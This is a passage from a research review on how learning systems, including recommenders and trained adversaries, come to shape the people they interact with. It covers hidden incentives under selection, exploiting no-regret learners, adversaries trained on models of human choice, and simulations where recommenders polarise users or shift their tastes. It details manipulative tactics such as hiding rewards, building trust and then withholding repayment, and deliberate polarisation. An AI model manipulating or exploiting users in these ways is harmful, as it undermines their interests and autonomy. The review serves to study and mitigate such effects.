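*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much experience is enough to learn shaping. The paper simplifies M-FOS so that it stores what it learns in a table, with an entry for each combination of situation and action. The learner treats each combination as bringing the highest possible reward until it has tried that combination a set number of times, which leads it to explore them all.

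Fung and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of steps at which the learner still falls noticeably short of the best policy, apart from an error due to the coarseness of the table. If the shaper remembers the last $h$ steps, the limit contains the factor

$$(|S||A|)^{2nh}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions in the game and $n$ is the number of players. Their version of matching pennies has one state, two actions and two players, so the factor is $16^h$. Each extra step of memory multiplies the limit by 16. Experiments with memories of two, three and four steps were consistent with this rate, although the researchers had to simplify the shaper's choice to heads or tails. A version that observed the players' full policies needed a table too large for their computer's memory, even in this game.

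A longer horizon also raises the limit, which is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^6$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by a million. So although a higher discount factor brings later sessions into the return, it can also make the best policy much harder to find.

These figures describe the worst case for a table, which learns about each history separately, even when two are almost the same. Neural networks can generalise across similar histories. Meulemans and colleagues' agents had memories of up to 200 rounds, which would require an impossibly large table, yet they learned to extort in 384,000 trials, or about 1.2 billion rounds of play.

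Meulemans and colleagues spread 384,000 histories over 3,000 successive updates. A company with a million users could collect that many histories, but if each update had to wait for a month of new behaviour, 3,000 updates would take 250 years. The company would have to make do with far fewer updates, reuse old data or train on simulated users, so slow feedback may be a greater obstacle to shaping than having too few users.

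### Selection between models

A system whose own training ignores the future can still end up shaping people if developers repeatedly choose between versions of it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, demonstrates this with very simple tests. In one of them, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
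|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated on the last step** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Defected on the last step** | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step. The agent learns by policy gradient with a discount factor of 0, so it should learn to defect. It passes the test if it defects.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, and each learner's own training still ignored the next step. The agents almost always passed without this selection but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

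The agents sometimes failed even when selection happened after every step and used only that step's reward. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so a steady cooperator scores 0 on each step, while a steady defector scores −0.5. Selection on the present reward can favour cooperators because that reward includes the effects of their past behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by separating two possible causes. They first replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised reward over the last several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the objective included reward from more than one step, so a longer horizon can be enough on its own to produce cooperation. In another experiment, they removed the outer process and used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. With a specially chosen starting point, the agent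 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs because its present action was correlated with its previous one. With other starting points, it always learned to defect.

The same study simulated news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and they used the service more if it showed them what they liked. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and selection copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With selection, recommenders became accurate sooner than without it, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated.

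Drift was built into this simulation, so the result concerns only how much selection added to it. Selection increased drift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, it was linked to slightly less drift, perhaps because weak predictors had not yet learned to benefit from changing their users.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the learner that arrives next gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's score relative to its rivals.

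In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. However, with only ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also eliminated the runs in which Q-learning agents mostly cooperated.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the environment did not work in the news simulation. The users in each copy had become different, so a recommender suited to one copy could be wrong for another. Swapping barely affected the drift under selection, and mainly made learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. A product whose users differ would face the same difficulty.

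### Choosing models by retention

Companies often compare versions of a product in an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of users. Suppose a company trains several assistants with a reward for each reply, tests each for a month and releases the one whose users return most often. The company's choice then depends on users' behaviour over the month, even though no assistant was trained on a reward that included it. If the winner becomes the starting point for the next round, repeated tests slowly optimise the assistants over a one-month horizon. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so we can only infer how far their results apply here.

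The length of a test can determine which version a company releases. For example, if users visit a video app daily and learn slowly ($a = 0.05$), a version that always shows striking items gets about 47 minutes per user over a week, compared with 56 for one that shows ordinary items. Over 30 days, the version with striking items gets about 251 minutes, compared with 240.

On the thirtieth day, the striking version gets 9.9 minutes per session and the ordinary one gets 8, because the striking version's users have spent a month forming a habit. A company that compared only that day's sessions would also choose the striking version, even without measuring retention. Population-based training could favour cooperators in the same way, even when it selects on a single step's reward.

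In other respects, A/B tests resemble the conditions under which selection had the least effect. Krueger and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour appeared only with large populations and short intervals, whereas a company may compare a handful of versions every few weeks. Suppose four versions differ by chance in how often they show striking items, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If test results depended only on this frequency, the winner would on average show striking items about 5 points more often than the typical version. If the frequency explained only 1% of the variation in test results, the average increase would be half a point. Training within sessions would then make striking items less frequent again before the next test.

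Engineers, though, can also create differences deliberately. They might compare a version that ends each answer with a question to one that doesn't, or try three different weights on a bonus for enthusiasm. Versions that differ this much can produce a large change in a single test. But the winning version may have kept its users because its answers were better, so a rise in retention doesn't show that the company has selected for shaping.

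A company could weaken this kind of selection by randomly choosing each user's version at every session. If one version built a habit, the extra minutes of use would mostly count towards other versions. But the same would happen to the trust that a version earned by giving honest advice, and the company would lose its evidence that the advice had helped.

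## Which learners can be shaped, and whether people are among them

The learner in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating when defecting would have given it a higher score. A learner that avoids such mistakes is harder to exploit, and theorists have worked out how much harder. Whether people learn well enough to be protected in this way is an empirical question.

### Regret

A learner's regret is the amount by which the best single action, played in every round, would have beaten what the learner actually did. If option $i$ would have paid $r_{i,t}$ in round $t$ and the learner chose option $i_t$, its regret over $T$ rounds is

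$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t}\big)$$

A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares each action the learner chose with the best replacement for it in the rounds where the learner chose it. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on wet days and cycles on dry ones, and no single way of travelling would have been faster over the whole year. She has no regret, but she has swap regret if the tram was always quicker than the bus on wet days.

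In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) calculated how much an optimiser, a player who knows the other party is learning, can gain from no-regret learners. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimiser could get in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy (possibly a random mix of actions) and letting the learner pick its best reply.

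| Learner or game | What the optimiser can get per round in a long game |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least about the Stackelberg value |
| A learner with no swap regret | No more than about the Stackelberg value |
| A no-regret learner with only two actions | No more than about the Stackelberg value |
| A no-regret learner in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss | No more than about the Stackelberg value |
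| Some common no-regret learners with three actions | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |

The first row means that avoiding regret doesn't stop a learner from being led. The optimiser plays its committed strategy with a slight tilt, so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other reply then costs the learner a little, and a no-regret learner can afford to make such replies only rarely. (The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant, in the sense that some mix of its other actions always does at least as well.)

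These limits imply that the ShapeLLM shaper's success in matching pennies depended on a poor learner. The learner lost 0.99 points a round, but the game's Stackelberg value is zero, so a no-regret learner would have lost almost nothing a round over a long game.

However, avoiding regret is not always wise, because regret is calculated as if the other player would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. In the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, defecting would by that measure have earned the learner one more point in every round in which it cooperated, so a no-regret learner almost never cooperates. Its average payoff can't be pushed much below −2 a round, but it also gets about −2 against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would have brought −1. Against the extortioner described earlier, it gets less than the −1.57 it could have had by always cooperating.

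### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

The last row of the table concerns mean-based learners, which nearly always choose whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Several popular no-regret algorithms work this way. Deng and colleagues give a small game in which such a learner can be exploited. Here it is with one small payoff set to 0.1, and with the optimiser's payoff first in each pair:

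| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would prefer to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimiser −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff can't exceed 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

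Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. During the first half, Left accumulates 50 points for the learner, Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500, so the learner plays Left. After the switch, Left loses a point a round, and about 50 rounds later its total has fallen to 0, level with Right. Mid now gives the learner 1 point a round, but its total is still around −450, so the learner moves to Right and stays there. The optimiser collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

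The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action would have given it more, so it has no regret. But Mid would have earned it 450 points in the rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is large. It mistakenly judged Mid by results from a period that had ended. A user makes a similar mistake if they try an app's search function when it is bad and never go back after it improves.

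The optimiser faces a planning problem against a learner like this. The learner's running totals form a state, and each of the optimiser's moves shifts that state towards a region where the learner will choose differently. Only the differences between the totals matter, so a learner with three actions has a two-dimensional state. This is a very simple version of the learning state that a recommender's users carry between sessions. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan in general, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) study how hard such calculations are. Training by trial and error only has to find a plan that earns more reward than leaving the learner alone, even if it isn't the best plan.

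### Adversaries trained against models of people

Nobody knows the rule by which a person learns, but researchers can fit a model to the person's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted such a model and then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it.

The researchers first recorded how people behaved in a task with no adversary, and trained a recurrent network to predict each next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then fixed the network's parameters and let the adversary play against it many times. The adversary's reward was the number of times over the whole task that the simulated person did what the researchers had specified. Finally, the adversary played against new human participants.

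Like the partner in Weis and colleagues' games, the network kept adapting although its parameters were fixed. The adversary's training did not differentiate through that adaptation, but in two of the three tasks the adversary had access to the network's internal state, which gave it a running estimate of what the person had learned. The simulation also avoided the problem of slow feedback. The researchers considered training directly on people infeasible because it would have taken too many interactions.

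In each trial, participants picked the left or right square on a screen and learned whether it had earned them a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it couldn't simply give the target more rewards. The researchers fitted the model to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated people.

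The adversary's main tactic was to hide the other side's rewards. It rewarded the target until a participant was likely to keep choosing it, then placed rewards on the other side while the participant was still choosing the target. If the participant switched, it briefly increased the target's rewards. Some simulated people tended to try the other side once and then return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after each such visit.

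The participants could not see where the rewards were before they chose, so an earlier reward could affect a later choice only through what they had learned from it. Frozen users would have chosen the same way whatever the adversary did, so training on them would not have favored one arrangement of rewards over another. The tactics therefore fit the definition of learned shaping, although the adversary learned them from a simulation.

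The adversary's strategies were also specific to human learning. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learners, which then chose the target 73.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one trained on the human model got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got simulated people to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

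Participants in the next experiment saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common ones (90% of trials) and do nothing for the rare ones. The adversary decided when the rare shapes appeared, without seeing how anyone responded. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. This influence depends mostly on lapses of attention, so it would work on someone whose concentration fades over time even if she learned nothing about the task.

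**Trusting a partner with money.** The last experiment used a ten-round investment game. In each round the participant received 20 units and could send any part of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to send back. If the participant sent 10 units, the partner received 30, and returning 10 of them left both with 20.

The partner was an adversary, trained on a model of how 232 people had played against random repayments. One version was trained to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and 209 people played against it. It began with high repayments, which made people invest more, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. M-FOS had followed a similar pattern against naive learners.

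Another version played 155 people and was rewarded only in the last round, for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also began by repaying generously to build trust, then repaid in proportion to what people invested. The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments. As with ShapeLLM, the system's objective determined who benefited.

### A competition to steer choices

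The task with two squares came from a contest. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would push people towards one of two options. They wanted to know whether using numerical models of choice, which they called choice engineering, would beat psychological rules of thumb. Each participant made 100 choices, and every schedule had to place 25 rewards on each option. A schedule could be fixed in advance or adapt to the participant's choices.

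Their own simulations showed how much a schedule depends on the right model. They simulated people as Q-learners and measured how often these chose the target:

| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapting to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| All the target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | – |
| Designed for Q-learners | 64% | 70% |
| Designed for a different model of choice, CATIE | 53% | 52% |

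Real people were about as easy to steer as the simulated ones. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the adaptive program that beat all the other entries. The 262 people tested on its two almost identical versions chose the target 69.8% of the time. The average shift from an even split was 1.16 times the typical spread between participants, which is a large effect.

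The program relied on people's fondness for patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the program stopped the pattern and resumed it only after she had committed to the target again. It placed most of the other option's rewards where a committed participant would miss them, or left them until the end.

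Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, so their result is evidence that people can be steered in this way, but not that training would find the method. Dezfouli and colleagues' learned adversary is evidence that training can find such a method, and it reached 70% in the same task, close to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' figure. The two methods were tested on different groups of people, and each moved them by about 20 percentage points.

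The competition's overall results are less clear on whether models beat intuition. It drew more than 3,000 participants, and *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) compared entries based on numerical models with entries based on psychological principles. According to Technion UK (2025), the most effective schedule came from the CATIE model. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who relied on a psychological hunch, say that their program came first. Both claims may be right, because the rules called for ranking fixed and adaptive schedules separately. The hand-written program beat the leading fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points.

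### Steered without regret

The participants in this contest learned well by the standard of regret. Each option held 25 rewards, so choosing either one in all 100 trials would have earned 25. Those who faced the winning program averaged about 25.4. The same is true of swap regret. If a participant had moved all her target choices to the other option, she would have gained 25 minus her actual total, which is about −0.4 on average.

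Regret measures what a learner loses compared with simple alternatives. In this task, the adversary gained when people preferred one side, and people could adopt that preference without increasing their regret. A company that earns more when users choose its own products over equally good ones could likewise gain without increasing its users' regret.

Splitting choices fairly evenly was a better strategy. Participants who did this earned 28 rewards on average, against 24.6 for the rest, partly because they were still trying the other option when its postponed rewards appeared. But someone who rarely tries an option gets little evidence that she should try it more often, and the target has in fact given her more rewards per choice. ShapeLLM's learner seems to have had the same problem.

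Participants in these tasks received 40 cents plus one cent for each reward, so even the best strategy would have earned them only a few cents more. People might explore more when the stakes are higher, such as when they are choosing a doctor or a pension, but most decisions inside a video app matter to them about as little as these choices did.

### People who face extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, people can see what they lose by being steered, and some of them resist. In an experiment that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski published in 2014, people played repeatedly against either extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners but earned less than the generous programs did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this reduced their own earnings too.

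*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* later found the opposite ranking when the games were long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. Refusing to cooperate is a way of punishing the other player, and people may see less point in punishing a program. If that is the reason, users of assistants could also be easier to extort, because they know they are dealing with software. The programs in both experiments followed fixed formulas, so the results show how people respond to extortion, but not whether a program trained on people would learn to extort them.

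A system can also learn how to influence people from past records. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people working together, using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past data. The recordings contained no examples of successful influence, but the agents combined parts of what they had seen and steered human partners towards better play. Companies hold far larger records of how people respond to their products, so a system may be able to learn to influence its users without live experiments.

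### What people learned in these experiments

Several of these experiments involved learning, but over short periods:

| Experiment | What changed | Learning or momentary choice | Where the steering came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues | Target chosen 70% of the time instead of 50% | Learning from the results of earlier choices | Reinforcement learning on simulated people |
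| Key pressing, Dezfouli and colleagues | 11.7 errors instead of 9.5 | Mostly momentary lapses | Reinforcement learning on simulated people |
| Investment game, Dezfouli and colleagues | How much people invested, and who earned more | Learning how far to trust a partner | Reinforcement learning on simulated people |
| Reward patterns, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | Target chosen 69.8% of the time instead of 50% | Learning from the results of earlier choices | Rules written by hand |
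| Extortion | How often people cooperated | Learning over repeated rounds | Fixed formulas |

The rounds of these tasks correspond to turns within a single session with a product. The experiments with two squares and with the investment game are good evidence that a system can learn to steer what people pick up during one session, but much weaker evidence about habits that form over weeks. Between sessions, people forget, talk to friends and use other products, which could undo the influence or make it harder to learn.

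The participants also did not know that anyone was trying to steer them. The contest's organisers meant the influence to be covert, and nobody had told the participants how a schedule allocated the rewards.

### Users who steer the system

People often have some idea of how a recommender works, and they act on it. In a 2024 study, Cen and colleagues gave people a custom music player. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and those participants used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey, nearly half of respondents said that they adjust their behaviour on real platforms to influence later recommendations. Some ignore things they like because they fear getting too much of the same.

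These users have learned something about the system and use it for their own ends. This makes their clicks harder for the system to interpret, because a listener may skip a song they enjoy.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies how far ahead a user must think for this to be worth the effort. The model treats a user as two decision-makers. A deliberate one decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive one decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the time the user spends. Some items are tempting and hold her for a long time, while others are shorter but do her more good.

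Suppose a user watches a tempting video for 20 minutes and a useful one for 10, and she always opens the useful one. If she also opens every tempting video, the algorithm gets the most watch time by showing her only those. The useful video yields more watch time only if she opens the tempting one less than half the time. The algorithm learns something about her from each refusal, but she misses whatever enjoyment the video would have given.

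Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can bring the algorithm into line with their interests, and the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A simplified example shows why. Say that a tempting video is worth 1 to the user and a useful one 3, and that the algorithm switches to useful videos for good after she has skipped $k$ tempting ones in a row. If she discounts each later video by a factor $\gamma$, skipping is worthwhile when

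$$\frac{3\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma > 3^{-1/k}$$

Steering an algorithm that responds after one skip requires $\gamma$ above 0.33. The threshold rises to 0.80 if the algorithm takes five skips to respond and 0.95 if it takes twenty, so steering a slower algorithm requires putting more weight on future rewards.

An easy way to object makes a large difference. If she could watch the tempting video and press a "less like this" button that reduced her payoff by 0.2, and the algorithm switched after one press, steering would be worthwhile at any $\gamma$ above about 0.09. In Shirali's model too, a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly shorten the critical horizon, because it lets users express a preference without giving up the item. The button helps only if the algorithm responds to it, and a company that maximises watch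 time may have little reason to make it respond.

The outcome also depends on other users, because the algorithm infers what kind of person a user is by comparing her behaviour with everyone else's. If most people who open tempting videos really do prefer them, a user with different interests has to work harder to distinguish herself from them.

Shirali's users and Deng and colleagues' optimiser both gain their advantage by committing to a strategy to which the other side adjusts. In Shirali's model, the user commits and the algorithm responds as well as it can to how users already behave. A recommender trained on long-term returns might lead instead, by settling on a policy to which its users adjust. The model does not cover this possibility, since it assumes that a user's interests stay fixed for the whole session and that only her choice of what to open is strategic.

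## Evidence from recommender systems

The evidence on recommenders comes from simulations and companies' tests on real users. In a simulation, researchers write the rule for how users change, so they can see whether a recommender learns to exploit it. Company tests cover millions of people, but they mostly measure watch time and return visits, which can rise for many reasons.

### Users who adopt convenient tastes

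Carroll and colleagues simulated users and represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Each item of content is also a direction, and it brings more engagement the closer it is to the user's tastes. The recommender chooses a mix of items for the feed, and the user picks one.

The feed then changes her in two steps. First, she comes to expect future feeds in which each kind of item has a share proportional to the cube of its present share. If today's feed is 60% politics and 40% cooking, she expects about 77% politics from now on. Then she shifts towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy, while still giving weight to her current tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model in which people choose their own preferences.

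All users started with tastes near 130° on the circle. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes were near 80°, and even more so near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes. They trained a myopic recommender with a discount factor of 0 and another recommender with a discount factor of 0.99. Their baseline was "natural shifts", the changes that happen when feeds are random.

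Under random feeds, most users drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other attractive region, far from where they started. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues scored the items users picked in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random feeds. The penalty in the last two rows adds the second and third scores to the recommender's objective, with equal weight.

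| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement by about 31%, but the recommended items had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, but it scored much better on the other two measures.

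The two unpenalised recommenders differed only in their discount factor. If users' tastes had been fixed, today's feed could have affected tomorrow's engagement only through what the user's choice revealed about her. Within the simulation, the extra shift under the long horizon is therefore good evidence that the recommender learned to shape users. But Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The simulated users also had to pick something from every feed and could never leave.

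A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a network to infer them from 10,000 recorded histories of ten choices each, assuming a known rule for how tastes lead to choices. They then trained a penalised recommender entirely on users simulated by this network. When tested on the original simulated users, its three scores added up to 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the recommender trained on those users directly. The network was less accurate for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, estimating a total of 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. A company using these estimates would have ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how much the worst one shifted users' tastes.

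### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political articles. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources. Whenever she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing ones, which is capped at 75%, is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users.

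The recommender was a simple Q-learner. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, though these users seldom clicked them. It then showed left-wing articles for most of the second half. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and it followed the same three phases with new users whose initial preferences did not appear in training.

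Kasirzadeh and Evans don't give the average growth factor in their main description, but a hypothetical factor of 1.1 illustrates why the strategy gets more clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would bring 0.7 clicks, but it would raise her chance of clicking left-wing articles to the 75% ceiling. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, would then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

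Their definition of exploiting user tampering is close to the test with frozen users, since it compares the recommender with one trained in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. They did not train this second recommender, but the world is simple enough to work out its best policy, which is to find out which side the user is on and then keep showing her that side. The right-wing articles in the second quarter do not fit that policy.

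A cruder recommender did almost as well by picking sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always recommending the one with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that policies can earn similar rewards without tampering. But about three of the ten random picks come from the other side, which weakens the comparison. At a growth factor of 1.1, those three would raise the user's 40% chance to about 53%, so the cruder recommender also benefits from accidental polarisation.

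Much of the result followed from the assumptions. Polarisation was the only way a user could change, and nobody became bored or annoyed by articles they disliked. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they call their version greatly simplified. The experiment shows that ordinary Q-learning can find such an effect without any built-in information about it, but not that real feeds have an effect that is as strong and as easy to find.

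### Users who learn from their own rewards

The left-wing user in that simulation doesn't really learn. Seeing an article changes her by a fixed multiplier, regardless of whether she clicks it or what she gets out of it. The user in Carroll and colleagues' model comes closer to learning because she forms an expectation from her feed, but a fixed formula still turns that expectation into new tastes.

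Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, made the users themselves reinforcement learners. Each user has a habit system, which remembers how rewarding each action has been, and a planning system, which works out where an action will lead. She combines their two estimates of an action's value:

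$$Q = \beta\,Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

A user with a low $\beta$ acts mostly out of habit. She can pursue a healthy activity, do nothing in particular or use social media. A short visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long visits can have harmful after-effects.

The recommender earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it, and it keeps a running average of each item's recent rewards. When most content was addictive, the majority of users developed what the researchers call addicted behaviour, repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over the better long-term plan. Users gradually left the platform for healthier activities when most content was not addictive. Few users in either setting settled into balanced use.

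Livella and colleagues then added a second module that earned points when users avoided content and lost points when they stayed too long. Balanced use became more common, but over time many users stopped using the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made balanced use more stable and, according to the researchers, substantially reduced addicted behaviour without sacrificing engagement. They give no rates for these results, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

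This recommender did not plan ahead. Its users formed habits from their own rewards, and rewarding the recommender for immediate acceptance was enough to produce overuse. Most of that influence is therefore incidental. Users accept an item more often once they are used to it, so a running average can still pick up some benefit from past influence, much as steady cooperators scored well in the hidden-incentives study.

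| Simulation | How the user changes | Can she stop using the system? | What the recommender optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | She expects more of the latest feed and adopts tastes to suit it | No | Engagement now, or over many steps |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Articles from the other side make her more likely to click her own | No | Clicks over 30 recommendations |
| Livella and colleagues | She learns from the rewards and penalties of her own actions | Yes | Her present response |

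The evidence does not cover a recommender that optimizes long-horizon return for users who learn from consequences and can leave. Such users might learn to avoid a recommender that exploited them, or they might form a habit before the harm became apparent.

### Adding later sessions to a short return

Training a real recommender on months of user behaviour takes a lot of data. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* proposes a shortcut called Short Horizon Policy Improvement (SHPI). The paper's main example is a shop that trains its recommender to make a sale in each session. The recommender succeeds every time, but customers never see what else the shop stocks, so they return less often than they might.

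SHPI starts from the records of the existing recommender, called $\mu$. It uses them to estimate $V^\mu(x)$, the total future reward that $\mu$ goes on to earn from a user in recorded state $x$. The new recommender then trains on short stretches of $k$ steps, roughly the length of a session, with this estimate as a bonus at the end:

$$A_k = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V^\mu(x_{t+k}) - V^\mu(x_t)$$

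$A_k$ measures how much better the stretch went than it would have under the old recommender. The bonus stands in for the later sessions, so a recommendation's score includes the drift it causes in users' behaviour without anyone simulating the months ahead.

In the two-session habit example, the estimate for the next session is 10.5 minutes for a user with the stronger habit and 8 minutes for anyone else. At a discount factor of 0.9, this difference adds 2.25 minutes to the striking item's score, more than the 2 minutes the item loses in the current session. A system trained on single sessions with this bonus therefore learns to show the item.

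The shortcut depends on what the company records. An ordinary policy gradient doesn't need data on the habit, but SHPI replaces the later minutes with a forecast based on the recorded state. If nothing in that state distinguishes users with a stronger habit from the rest, all users get the same bonus and the incentive to steer disappears. The old recommender must also have shown the striking item sometimes, or the records will contain no sign of its effect.

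The forecast also assumes that the old recommender takes over after the short stretch, so it undervalues plans that need several recommendations in a row to differ from the old recommender's. In the polarisation example, an old recommender that picked sources at random would show left-wing articles only a third of the time, so it would get only a third of the benefit of making a user more likely to click them. Repeating the estimate with data from the improved recommender can gradually correct this.

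The method formally assumes that users' preferences stay constant. But the shop's customers still adapt, because they learn what the shop is good for, and that determines when they come back. The paper leaves tests with changing preferences and deployment in a live system to future work.

The most realistic test of SHPI used a simulator fitted to 120,000 interactions with 10,000 users of a live service over three weeks. The reward was based on how likely a user was to renew a subscription. SHPI scored −0.29, against −0.69 for the simulated logging policy, −1.02 for a standard offline reinforcement learning method and −1.53 for a method that looked only one step ahead. The margins of error for SHPI and the logging policy overlap, so it is uncertain whether SHPI improves on the policy already in place.

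### What platforms reward

YouTube and Meta led some of the early work on reinforcement learning for recommenders, which Carroll and colleagues credit with significant gains in real-world performance. YouTube's contributions included a policy-gradient recommender and SlateQ, which values a list of videos by estimating the long-term value of each one.

More recent deployments show how platforms try to keep users coming back. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, retention is a standard measure of success but hard to turn into a reward. *PrefRec*, a paper with several Kuaishou co-authors, explains that nobody can tell which of many videos made a person visit more often, and that a reward given only at the end of a session is too sparse to learn from. In its method, a person or a program compares two user histories and marks the better one, for example the history of a user who became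 more active rather than less. A network learns from these judgements to give a reward for each recommendation, and the recommender trains on the sum of those rewards.

If *PrefRec*'s reward network learns its task well, the recommender gets more reward for turning occasional users into frequent ones. This directly rewards changing people's behaviour, whether the change comes from habit or from better videos.

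*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that optimises the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The company first used it on live streams, with revenue as the goal, and then on short videos. A viewer's attachment to a creator is partly learned, so this reward, too, could favour recommendations that build habits.

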